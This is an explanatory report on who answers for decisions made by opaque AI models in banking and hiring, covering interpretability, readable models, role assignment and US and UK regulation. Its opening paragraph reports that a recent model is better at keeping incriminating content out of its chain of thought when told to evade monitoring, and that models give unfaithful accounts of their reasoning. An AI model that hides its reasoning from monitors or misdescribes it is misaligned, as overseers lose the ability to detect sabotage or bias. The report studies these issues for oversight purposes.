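The newest models may make matters worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. Those findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and they concern sabotage more than loan decisions. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also finds its latest model harder to monitor. They add that Anthropic's internal tests still show unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. None of the three companies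 publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. Developers also have reasons to keep the raw reasoning private, since competitors could use it to train their own models. A bank that rents a model may therefore have to rely on a chain of thought it can't see in full.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, instead of relying on what the model writes. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) offers a clear example of its practical value. The researchers asked models to screen résumés and instructed them not to discriminate. The instructions worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points by race or gender, in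 favour of Black and female candidates. The researchers also examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model's reasoning never mentioned either.

For models with open weights, they then changed the activations directly. They averaged the activations for each of two groups of applicants and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction in the model's internal space that tracked race or gender. While the model was screening résumés, they shifted its activations to the midpoint along that direction, so that it could no longer easily tell the groups apart. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1. The models' scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

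A bank with its own copy of a model could use this method now, but one that rents access through a supplier generally can't, because it can't reach the model's activations. The bank would also have to suspect race before it could find a direction for race, and the model might be using writing style instead. Above all, the method changes how the model treats groups of people but doesn't produce a reason for any one refusal.

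Tracing a single answer through a large model is possible but laborious. In 2025 Anthropic researchers published a method for doing so, which gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one example, a model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it produced a description of carrying the one, the method taught in schools. A bank's complaints department is unlikely to be able to perform this kind of analysis on a loan application any time soon.

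### The case for using only readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that people who try to explain opaque models are solving the wrong problem. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model perfectly, it would be the model and nobody would need the original. If a simplified account agrees with the model on 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the model's decisions for the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell whether she is in that 10%.

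Rudin also argues that firms don't usually have to give up accuracy to get a readable model, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as income or age. For example, one model uses a few rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use. Rudin suggests that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well.

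Many researchers reply that complex models are often more accurate, as Krishna and colleagues observe of deep neural networks. Suppose a readable model wrongly refuses 9% of good applicants and an opaque one 8%. At a bank with 10,000 good applicants a year, using the readable model would deny loans to 100 more of them, though the bank could explain each refusal. Rudin's proposal doesn't strictly cover this case, since the two models don't perform equally. But it does require the bank to show that the gap exists, and a bank that never built a readable model can't do so. The proposal is hardest to apply to letters, calls and images, where the raw inputs are words or pixels and a short list of rules tends to work badly. AI-first firms have adopted language models for these same tasks.

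Others reply that a good record matters more than an explanation. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors rightly prescribe treatments whose mechanisms nobody understands, as long as trials show that they work. A bank could likewise defend a model by its test results. Those results bear on whether the bank's decisions are justified overall, but a low average error rate doesn't help the van owner if the model got her case wrong. An explanation might have revealed that the bank had recorded someone else's missed payments under her name.

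People may trust readable models too much. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes.

Rudin's argument seems strong for ordinary credit scoring, where the inputs are a few dozen meaningful facts and a wrong refusal does real harm. It is weaker where no readable model is nearly as accurate, or where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

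### People explain themselves badly too

Defenders of opaque models often add that human decision-makers are opaque. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. They gave plausible explanations that left out the real cause, much as language models do with planted hints. A credit officer who says that the van owner's accounts "didn't feel right" may know no more about the true reason.

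It would be unfair to demand perfect explanations of a model's decisions when no credit officer can perfectly explain their own. But a bank's officers have different blind spots, so some of their mistakes will cancel out or come to light when they compare notes, while a model applies the same flaws to every applicant.

On the other hand, a model is far easier to experiment on than a person. A bank can run the van owner's application through a model hundreds of times, changing her income pattern, her name or the tone of her letter, and see which changes alter the result, whereas an officer who has already judged her can't do so afresh. With a language model, the bank would need to run each variation more than once, because identical inputs can produce different answers. These tests work only if the bank has kept her application, the instructions and the exact version of the model used to refuse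 her.

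## Who inside the firm answers for a model's decision?

Someone at the bank has to keep the van owner's application and the version of the model used to refuse her, someone has to run the tests, and someone has to decide whether to keep using the model if the tests show that it handles seasonal incomes badly. Large firms may divide this work among nine or more roles, and the people who see a model's mistakes often can't stop them.

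### What each person can know and change

An *accountable executive* is the named senior person who answers to the board and to regulators for a model's use. A *use-case owner* manages the part of the business that uses the model and decides how staff act on its output. At a bank, these might be the head of credit and the manager of small-business lending. A *validator* checks whether a model works as intended and what its limits are, normally before anyone uses it.

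| Role | What they usually know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Board | What executives report to it | Strategy, budgets, the chief executive |
| Chief executive | Targets and results across the firm | Almost anything, but rarely looks at one model |
| Chief AI officer | Which AI projects exist and how far along they are | Tools, standards and often the AI budget |
| Accountable executive | Why the firm uses the model, and its main risks | Whether the use continues |
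| Use-case owner | What the output does to customers and staff | Cut-offs, staffing, when a person steps in |
| Developer | The data, the design and known weaknesses | The model itself |
| Validator | How the model did in tests | Whether it goes live, if the firm grants a veto |
| Front-line user | Individual cases that look wrong | One case at a time, if allowed to overrule the model |
| Internal audit | Whether people followed the firm's rules | Nothing directly, but it reports to the board |

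A policy that states only that the head of credit is responsible for the model leaves open who chooses the training records, who sets the cut-off and who deals with complaints.

The people who know how a model behaves also tend not to be the people with authority over it. A credit officer may notice that the model rejects market traders every winter but can't change the cut-off. The board could end the model's use, but it sees a quarterly slide on default rates that doesn't mention the traders.

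In a survey of 2,000 technology executives by IBM (2026), two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control, and 70% of all respondents said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. IBM sells tools for controlling AI, but the complaint is plausible at firms that have told every team to start using it, and executives can't justify the use of systems they don't know exist.

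### Who directors and executives think is in charge

The consultancy Pearl Meyer, which advises on executive pay and leadership, surveyed 108 directors, executives and other managers in February and March 2026. Gerut (2026) reported in *Boards say the C-suite owns the AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree* that 90% of directors placed responsibility for leading AI with the C-suite (the most senior executives) and the people who report directly to them. Members of the C-suite were split, with 32% choosing the C-suite itself, 27% the leaders of business units, 22% the level just below the C-suite, and 17% the heads of functions such as HR, finance and legal.

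Directors and C-suite executives disagree less than the percentages suggest. *While AI Is Advancing, Leadership Systems Are Not* (Jayne and Thies, 2026) had only 11 directors and 41 C-suite executives among its respondents. The 90% of directors who chose the C-suite or the level below it were ten people, split evenly between the two. About 22 of the 41 executives also chose one of those levels. The survey asked which level needed the "most attention and capability" to manage AI, which is a different question from who should answer for its mistakes.

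Thies told Gerut that executives worry less about who owns AI because so many of them are involved in it, while a director viewing it from outside may conclude that nobody is in charge. Both could be right. When HR, legal and IT each handle part of a hiring model, the work may go smoothly, but it may be unclear who should explain the result to a rejected applicant.

Pearl Meyer asked about ownership more directly in May and June. Of 116 respondents, 48% said their organisation consistently had clear executive ownership of AI decisions, according to *AI Execution Puts Executive Confidence to the Test* (Thies and Jayne, 2026). The figure was 57% among managers below the C-suite and 53% among directors, but only 34% in the C-suite. Only 19 directors and 35 C-suite members answered another AI question in the survey, so the 34% is probably about a dozen people. Gerut (2026) pointed out in *Companies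 are spending trillions on AI* that the executives likely to be carrying out AI projects were the least convinced that anyone clearly owned the decisions.

Only 11% of respondents chose decision rights and accountability when asked for the most significant changes that AI was driving in their firms, while 42% chose data governance and infrastructure.

### The chief AI officer

Some firms have responded by creating the post of chief AI officer. In IBM's *The 2026 CEO study* (2026), which surveyed 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders between February and April 2026, 76% of organisations had one, up from 26% in 2025. The 2025 figure seems to come from a different exercise, reported in IBM's *Chief AI Officers cut through complexity to create new paths to value* (July 2025). IBM contacted more than 2,300 organisations to find chief AI officers to interview, and 26% had one. Some of the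 increase may therefore reflect a change in whom IBM asked.

Other counts are much lower. A survey of nearly 110 very large companies found that 38.5% had a chief AI officer or equivalent, up from 33.1% a year earlier, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *The State of AI* (2026). The Official Board's *AI Takes the lead* examined the top two levels below the chief executive at 45,000 companies and found 286 people with that exact title in October 2025, or about one for every 157 companies. This count misses people with similar titles, while a chief executive answering IBM's survey might include anyone who leads on AI. It seems likely that many firms have someone who coordinates AI but far fewer have an executive who works only on AI.

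It is also hard to tell from an AI officer's title who answers for mistakes. The officers IBM surveyed in 2025 said that firms had created their job mainly to drive AI strategy and speed up adoption. Of these officers, 61% controlled the AI budget and 57% reported to the chief executive or the board. Someone with that mandate is well placed to find out what AI the firm has, but is a poor choice as its main critic because stopping a project counts against them.

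IBM has no chief AI officer. Colleagues named the executive Joanne Wright as the nearest equivalent. In IBM's *The rise and ROI of the chief AI officer*, she says she is accountable for how AI changes the way the company works, but adds, "I don't 'own' AI." Each of IBM's leaders answers for adoption in their own team. The energy technology company Schneider Electric, which created a chief AI officer post in 2021, has a central group that sets standards and supplies tools, while staff in the business units use AI in their work. Under either arrangement, the person to question about a particular decision should be in the business unit, and the firm still has to name that person.

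### Four ways to divide the responsibility

A firm can name one owner for each use of a model. Regulators and customers with complaints then know whom to contact, and the owner has a personal reason to ask hard questions before launch. But the owner may be judging a tool they chose to buy. In a survey by the certification firm Schellman, 42% of organisations left decisions about buying and adopting AI to the chief information officer or head of IT. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) argues that in most of these organisations the same executive answers for any failure, and so has an incentive to rate the tool as low-risk. Schellman sells audits of such arrangements, but the conflict of interest it describes is real. It recommends keeping a single owner but requiring advice from legal, security and the teams that use the tool. An owner can also become a scapegoat if the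 firm blames them for failures without giving them the power to change anything.

A central committee of lawyers, engineers and HR staff can apply the same standards to every department, and it may notice that two teams are about to make the same mistake. But a committee that meets for two hours a month and oversees 200 uses of AI has about seven minutes a year for each. Members see the papers that a project team chose to write, and after a failure each member can say that the committee approved the project. RockCyber's *AI governance playbook*, a consultant's guide, describes the most common failure as a committee with nine names and no accountable person.

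**Each business line answers for its own AI.** The lending department, for example, knows its customers and can act without waiting for a meeting. But it also profits from the loans, so it has a motive to overlook harm to other people, and its standards may differ from other departments'.

Some departments don't want the responsibility. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers had AI in their core business. Some described departments that thought another team should handle AI compliance, especially the documentation, because it distracted them from their main goals. Ten of the 15 raised the need for clearer lines of responsibility. Three worked in places that had formed AI councils or steering committees, partly to get around this. The researchers found the interviewees through their own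 contacts, so the numbers don't measure how common the attitude is. But it is understandable when staff aren't rewarded for compliance work, as with a lending manager whose bonus depends on loans and not on keeping good model records.

One senior data analyst told McCormack and colleagues that, in sectors such as finance and insurance, analysts present senior leaders with options for trading off profit against bias. The options are usually about which facts the model should use, and the leaders choose with their financial targets in mind. In choosing, those leaders make a decision about the model, and they should have to justify it even if they have never seen the code.

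In a three-lines structure, the department that operates the model manages its everyday risks. A separate risk or compliance team sets limits, tests the model and can object. Internal audit checks whether both did their jobs and reports to the board. Banking supervisors have long expected something similar for models. The Playbook on AI risk from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends part of this structure. It advises firms to put AI development and testing under separate management, and suggests that testers report through risk managers or directly to executives, so that a team attached to its own project can't easily ignore them.

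This arrangement deals best with conflicts of interest, and it suits opaque models because a tester can measure how a model behaves without knowing why. But it is slow and expensive, and a firm of 40 people can't staff it. Operators may become careless because they expect the risk team to catch mistakes, while the risk team relies on operators to report changes.

Firms can combine these schemes. A use that affects people's jobs or money probably needs a named owner in the business line and a tester who doesn't work for that owner. A tool that summarises meetings may need only the owner.

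### A hiring filter that nobody stopped

Suppose a warehouse company gets 1,000 applications a month for supervisor jobs, 300 of them from qualified people. Its chief AI officer, who has a target for automating office work, chooses a filter that scores each application from 0 to 100. The data team trains it on past supervisors' applications. A validator tests it and finds that rejecting scores below 50 would turn away 400 applicants a month, including 30 who are qualified. The HR director accepts this and signs the approval.

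In the first week, recruiters say they have too many candidates to interview. The head of recruitment raises the cut-off to 60, which takes a minute and needs nobody's permission. The filter now rejects 650 people a month, including 90 who are qualified. Many of the qualified applicants learned to run a shift in the army or in a hospital, and they describe the work in words that past supervisors rarely used.

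After six months the filter has rejected 540 qualified people, 360 more than the validator's test implied. Plenty of employees have seen part of the problem:

- Recruiters see only the applicants who pass.
- An assistant in the careers inbox sends a standard reply to everyone who complains, and doesn't count the complaints.
- Two warehouse managers remark that they no longer get candidates from the army. The head of recruitment blames the job market.
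- The validator has moved on to another model and doesn't know about the new cut-off.
- The chief AI officer and the board see a chart of recruiters' hours saved, which looks excellent.
- An engineer could switch the filter off in seconds, but hasn't heard of any complaints and isn't sure who would have to agree.
- Internal audit plans to examine the filter next year.

The head of recruitment did most of the damage, but may have taken 50 for a default setting, because nobody had explained that it was the only cut-off anyone had tested. The HR director approved the filter without asking who could change it. The chief AI officer picked a measure of success that improved as the filter rejected more people. Opacity made the pattern harder to spot, since nothing in a score of 57 shows that an applicant lost points for writing "ward" instead of "shift". But the company could have caught the problem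 without understanding the model at all, had it assigned the work like this:

1. The head of recruitment owns the filter, and answers for the qualified people it rejects as well as for the hours it saves.
2. Nobody changes the cut-off, the model or the type of job until the validator has tested the change. The validator reports to the head of risk, and can say no.
3. Each month two recruiters read 200 rejected applications, chosen at random, without seeing the scores. If 22 or more come from qualified people, the filter stops and recruiters read everything until the validator has found out why.
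4. The assistant in the careers inbox logs every complaint and passes the log to the head of recruitment and the validator each week. A recruiter rereads the application of anyone who complains and gives them a reason of the recruiter's own.
5. The recruitment manager on duty and the engineer on call can each switch the filter off without asking anyone.
6. The HR director is the accountable executive, and reports the monthly sample to the board next to the hours saved.
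7. Internal audit checks after three months that the recruiters read the samples and that the filter stopped when it should have.

The limit of 22 comes from the validator's test. With the cut-off at 50, 30 of every 400 rejected applicants are qualified, so a sample of 200 should contain about 15 of them. With the cut-off at 60, it should contain about 28. A limit of 22 gives roughly a 90% chance of catching the problem in the first month, and a false alarm about one month in 20. Reading the 200 applications takes about 17 hours a month, at five minutes each. The check depends on recruiters reading carefully and being able to recognise a qualified supervisor on paper.

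Assigning responsibility would not have prevented every rejection of a qualified applicant. Even at the tested cut-off, the filter rejects 180 qualified people in six months, and the HR director must be able to explain why that is acceptable. The director could argue that tired recruiters used to reject more, if the company had measured how many they rejected.

### What NIST and ISO ask about roles

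Most of that assignment has a counterpart in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that firms in many industries use. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends that firms document roles and lines of communication and make them clear to people throughout the organisation (Govern 2.1), that executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (Govern 2.3), and that firms distinguish the people who oversee a system from those who use it (Govern 3.2). In the example, the head of recruitment was doing both jobs but had been told about only one.

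Under other items, experts who didn't build the system, or independent assessors, should take part in regular assessments (Measure 1.3). People affected by the system should be able to report problems and appeal, and the firm should use their reports when it evaluates the system (Measure 3.3). The company's standard reply to complaints would fail the item on appeals, even if its organisation chart set out roles clearly. Someone should also be assigned to switch off a system that doesn't work as intended (Manage 2.4).

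NIST's Playbook turns these items into questions a firm can ask itself. They include who is ultimately responsible for the AI's decisions, whether that person knows its intended uses and limits, and whether the person who receives a concern has the authority to limit or stop the system. NIST leaves the answers to the firm and says the framework's actions are not a checklist. It is also revising the 2023 version.

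ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and a firm can pay an outside auditor to certify that it complies. In comparing the standard with its own framework, NIST matches its item on documented roles to the standard's clause 5.3, on roles, responsibilities and authorities, and to the standard's guidance on AI roles in section B.3.2. Standards of this type require top management to assign responsibilities and make them known, but don't specify who should hold them. The warehouse company could probably have met that requirement by naming the HR director.

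Certification adds an outside check, but some of McCormack and colleagues' interviewees were sceptical of such checks in general. They described bonuses that depended on winning certificates, and auditors who discussed problems with a company before anything went into the official report. They also thought auditors paid more attention to whether documents existed than to their quality. An auditor of the hiring filter would learn more from examining last month's 200 applications than from reading the list of roles.

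### Does naming an owner change anything?

The available figures support clear leadership, but they are weak evidence that it prevents bad decisions. IBM reported in 2025 that organisations with a chief AI officer got a 10% greater return on their AI spending, and in 2026 that the difference was 5%. A survey of 820 decision-makers by the research firm Futurum (2026) found that organisations with such an officer were nearly three times as likely to reach the firm's top level of "AI maturity". In Pearl Meyer's second survey, 56% of respondents whose senior team consistently worked well together reported clear ownership of AI decisions, compared with 30% of the rest.

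These are all correlations. A firm that already does well with AI has more reason to appoint someone to run it, and a well-managed firm is likely to have both clear roles and good results. In Pearl Meyer's survey the same people rated both the teamwork and the ownership, so anyone inclined to give high ratings would raise both figures. The outcomes are also the wrong ones for judging accountability, because the hiring filter would have raised the company's return on AI spending while it was turning good applicants away.

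In IBM's survey of technology executives, organisations reported an average of 54 incidents a year in which an AI agent did something unintended or harmful that a person had to correct. Those that built controls into their systems had 25% fewer incidents than those that relied on manual governance. This too is a correlation, and it concerns automatic controls more than named owners. It fits the Replit case, where an instruction to the agent failed and separating the databases was the better fix. Someone still has to decide which controls to build and who may turn them off.

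A large firm could test whether appointing owners helps it respond to faults sooner. If it had 40 similar uses of AI without clear owners, it could appoint owners for 20 chosen at random, plant the same harmless faults in all 40, and count the days until somebody noticed and acted.

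## How do banks assign responsibility for models they cannot fully explain?

Banks have had longer than most firms to work out who should be responsible for a model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, gave its examiners guidance on credit scoring models in 1997. In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued general guidance on models, known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

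Bankers use the term "model risk management" for the practices that grew up around this guidance. One person is responsible for the decision to rely on a model, and someone else looks for reasons not to rely on it. No one is required to explain every score. If a regulator asks about the van owner, the head of credit may not know why she scored 540, but should know what the bank tested, what it found and why it decided to use the model.

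### One credit model from start to finish

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The bank's neural network is a model in this sense, and the old rule about debt payments above 40% of income is not. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is the text of SR 26-2, covers most of a model's life but leaves each bank to decide who does what. The van owner's bank might divide the work like this:

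| Stage | What the bank does | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Writes down what the model is for | Manager of small-business lending |
| Inventory | Adds the model to a central list | Model risk team |
| Testing | Tries the model on loans it hasn't learned from | Lead developer |
| Validation | Looks for errors and limits | Validator |
| Approval | Decides whether to use the model, and on what conditions | Head of credit |
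| Monitoring | Compares predictions with what borrowers do | Manager of small-business lending |
| Retirement | Switches the model off and keeps the records | Head of credit |

The statement of purpose might be "to estimate the chance that a small business borrowing up to £25,000 will default within a year". Developers can then see what they need to build, and everyone else can see what the model isn't for. If a colleague later uses it to assess £250,000 property loans, it may do damage even if it is still accurate on small loans. The agencies warn that even a sound model carries high risk when people misuse it, and they advise further analysis before a bank uses a model for a new purpose.

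The inventory entry would record the model's version, owner, data and known limits, along with any other models that depend on it. The bank needs to track these dependent models because one error can affect several models. If the same faulty record of missed payments feeds both the lending model and the model that estimates future losses, the bank will misjudge both its borrowers and its own finances. Keeping the inventory complete is harder in a firm that has told all its staff to use AI. American Banker's *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, raises the question of whether banks can list every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and personal accounts on work devices.

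Developers usually test a model in two ways. For an out-of-sample test, they might train it on four-fifths of the loans from 2018 to 2022 and see how well it predicts the rest. For an out-of-time test, they would try it on loans from 2023. The second test is generally harder because interest rates and borrowers have changed since the training period.

After launch, the manager of small-business lending watches for a gap between the model's predictions and actual results. The bank should decide in advance how big a gap matters. For example, if the model predicts that 6% of borrowers will default, the manager might have to tell the head of credit once the actual rate passes 8%. The bank could then rebuild the model, adjust it, or add an overlay, a correction that staff apply to its output.

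The agencies don't describe retiring a model, but how a bank does it affects anyone who complains about a decision. Suppose the bank replaces its model in June and the van owner complains in September about a refusal in March. The bank can rerun her application on the model that refused it only if it kept the old version, so it shouldn't delete a model while people can still challenge its decisions.

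### How a validator checks a model that nobody can read

SR 26-2 divides validation into three parts. To assess *conceptual soundness*, the validator examines the model's design and data. *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's output with what happened. *Ongoing monitoring* repeats such checks after launch, as customers and markets change.

A validator can check the readable sum described earlier line by line. Missed payments should lower a score, so a weight that makes them raise it suggests a problem. A neural network can't be read this way, and the agencies address this in a single sentence, accepting that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating a model's theory.

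Interpretability measures would include Shapley values, with the weaknesses that such tools have. Benchmarking means comparing the model with another one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the validator builds a simple, readable model and runs both it and the network on 10,000 past borrowers, whose loans credit officers approved before the bank had a network. The models disagree about 700 borrowers, including 180 traders with seasonal incomes whom the network would refuse and the readable model would accept. Seasonal traders are only 5% of the borrowers but at least a quarter of the disagreements. The validator still can't tell why the network gives them low scores, but now knows to investigate that group.

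Outcomes analysis can settle which model is right. The network's scores imply that about 29 of the 180 traders would default, but only 12 did. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the network overestimates the risk of lending to people like the van owner. If the bank had lent to only 18 such traders, the network would have predicted about three defaults and the bank might have seen one, a gap that could easily be chance. A bank can therefore misjudge a small group for years without having enough loans to detect the error.

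Benchmarking a network against a readable model does not reveal errors that both share. If the records treat a trader's quiet winter as a loss of income, both models may learn that mistake and give matching results.

The validator's test worked only because officers had lent to people whom the network would refuse. After launch, the bank stops lending to most of them, so monitoring mostly finds loans to people who default, not wrongful refusals. The bank's best chance to find wrongful refusals is therefore before launch, unless it still lends to a random sample of the people the network rejects.

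This makes one exception in SR 26-2 more worrying. The agencies say that validation generally comes before a model's first use, but that an urgent business need may justify using a model before it is validated, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. An AI-first bank could call most launches urgent, and closer monitoring wouldn't reveal the van owner's problem.

### Effective challenge

A validator who finds a fault in a model needs somebody to act on it. The agencies use the term *effective challenge* for critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. These experts need the skill to find problems, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. SR 11-7 had listed much the same conditions, which it called competence, incentives and influence.

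Validators are not independent if their bonuses depend on launching models on time, and they lack standing if the head of credit can ignore even an excellent review. The agencies add that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on where validators sit in the organisation. That is reasonable, since a separate department can do poor work, but a bank could also use it to justify leaving validation with people who report to the model's owner.

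Suppose the validator at the van owner's bank can block a launch. The developers object that seasonal traders are only 5% of applicants and that retraining the network would take four months. The head of credit could approve the network on condition that credit officers decide those traders' applications without it. The bank records the condition in the inventory, and the manager of small-business lending has to show each quarter that staff are following it. An officer then reads the van owner's application, and the head of credit can tell a regulator that the bank doesn't rely on the network for seasonal traders because it is known to fail on them, although nobody has explained the network.

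### What the American guidance leaves out

The US agencies state that SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for departing from it. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or to engage in "unsafe or unsound practices". In August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a final rule on such practices, which the OCC (2026) described as part of an effort to focus supervisors on the most significant risks. Supervisors will surely pay attention to a model that could cause a bank to fail, but a model that wrongly refuses loans to a few hundred traders is more likely to raise issues under consumer law, for instance through the duty to give refused borrowers reasons.

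The agencies also exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 would cover a network that scored the van owner, but not a language model that summarised her bank statements or an agent that sent the refusal. The agencies say only that a bank's own governance should determine the right controls for those systems. AI-first strategies depend heavily on language models and agents, and banks are adopting them quickly with little guidance from the regulators who have the most experience with models. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for information about how banks use generative and agentic AI.

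### "Super Intelligence" and the OCC's examiners

The OCC returned to the excluded systems on November 4, 2026, when it announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Since an executive order that autumn, "Super Intelligence" has been the US government's name for what it used to call artificial intelligence.

Under the framework, a bank may grade its uses of AI by what could go wrong, how much autonomy the system has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The agencies wouldn't necessarily count the simple agent as a model under SR 26-2.

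This way of grading suits opaque models because a bank can judge what a system can do without knowing how it works. The network that scored the van owner should get a higher grade if it sent refusals by itself than if it only advised a credit officer. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors, including whether the bank can reverse the result, how the result affects customers, and how well anyone can explain it.

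The framework's advice on responsibility is familiar. It suggests that boards and senior managers may name accountable executives and use-case owners, keep a complete inventory, and give someone the authority to approve a system at key stages of its life cycle. A bank may also monitor rare but serious failures as well as average performance, since an agent that handles 9,999 payments correctly could still send the next one to a fraudster. The framework describes a human on the loop as someone with the authority and practical ability to step in, which can be difficult to ensure.

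Most of these suggestions are things a bank "may" or "could" do. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reported that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that the OCC doesn't expect them to use it to assess themselves. Morrison Foerster points out that it still shows banks what examiners may look for. In Bovens's terms, the OCC has given a forum better questions to ask but attached no consequences to bad answers, so any consequences would have to come from existing law.

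The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and disclosed that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the text. It didn't name the reviewer, but James Gallagher, its chief national bank examiner, signed the bulletin.

### Britain's named managers

British regulators put more weight on individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers, enforces the regime alongside the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees firms' financial soundness. Either can act against a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a rule breach in their part of the business. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that managers must also take reasonable steps to keep their area under effective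 control, and must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies.

The regulators have declined to create a senior manager role for AI. Responsibility usually falls first on the chief operations officer, who runs the technology, and the chief risk officer, who sets the risk controls. But a manager in charge of credit applications is responsible for how the bank handles them, whether or not it uses AI, and Addleshaw Goddard doubts that such a manager could avoid responsibility by blaming colleagues in IT. All three managers might have to account for different parts of the decision to refuse the van owner. This is close to Bovens's idea of judging individuals by their contributions, except that the bank divides responsibility before anything goes wrong.

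Earlier IT failures give some idea of what reasonable steps are. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the company that ran the new system. The PRA faulted him for not making sure TSB got enough assurance that the supplier was ready, rather than for being unable to follow the code. Addleshaw Goddard infers from past cases that managers should think carefully about what an AI tool is for and what it depends on, examine how staff tested it, take care over approval, and check how well it performs.

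Firms and MPs both wanted more specific guidance. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the regulators and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Ropes & Gray. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers should have before they rely on AI.

The FCA launched a review that same month under Sheldon Mills, who reported in July. No participating firm wanted to change senior managers' accountability, although many wanted clearer guidance, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. The Mills Review found the existing framework sound and rejected a separate AI rulebook. It describes five levels of autonomy, ranging from a person using AI as a tool to AI acting within agreed limits while a person observes. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review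 says about AI in financial services* explains that accountability becomes harder to demonstrate at the higher levels, but managers remain accountable even when they don't directly control how a model behaves or changes. The review advised the FCA to keep its own use of AI below the highest level, so that human supervisors still make the key decisions.

The FCA published its promised guide, *AI in financial services* (2026), on October 19 and updated it on December 1. The guide gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and its trials with firms. It covers the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, and it applies existing rules instead of adding new ones, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). On November 24 the FCA also published its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach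 to Agentic AI* (2026).

The FCA met the Committee's deadline, but David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the October guide reveals little about what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). A manager can learn from examples what excellent and terrible firms do and still not know the minimum standard. Enforcement may clarify that standard. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers have warned the FCA will act on failings it has detected at more than 200 firms.

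### Can managers answer for what they don't understand?

One objection to the British regime is that it's unfair to hold managers responsible for tools they don't understand. The Treasury Committee heard that some senior managers struggled to judge the risks of complex, opaque tools, particularly to consumers. Managers can take a course or hire an expert, but Addleshaw Goddard doubts that detailed checks are realistic when a supplier keeps the tool's workings secret. It also seems unfair to punish managers for failing to foresee problems that the tool's developers couldn't foresee either.

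Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a manager who approves an AI tool after a successful trial, knowing that it may behave unexpectedly in some cases. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the customer gets the same result as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails and causes serious harm. The firm thinks there are strong arguments that the manager isn't personally culpable, but accepts that the point is arguable under the current rules.

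A manager's responsibility depends largely on what the trial showed. If the tool fails 5% of customers, a trial with 200 of them should produce about ten serious failures. A manager who saw ten and launched anyway would need a strong justification. If there were none, either the trial left out the kind of customer the tool fails, or something changed after launch, and a manager can ask about both without understanding the model. Responsibility also depends on how soon the manager found out about the failures and stopped the tool. With 10,000 customers a month, each month of delay would harm another 500.

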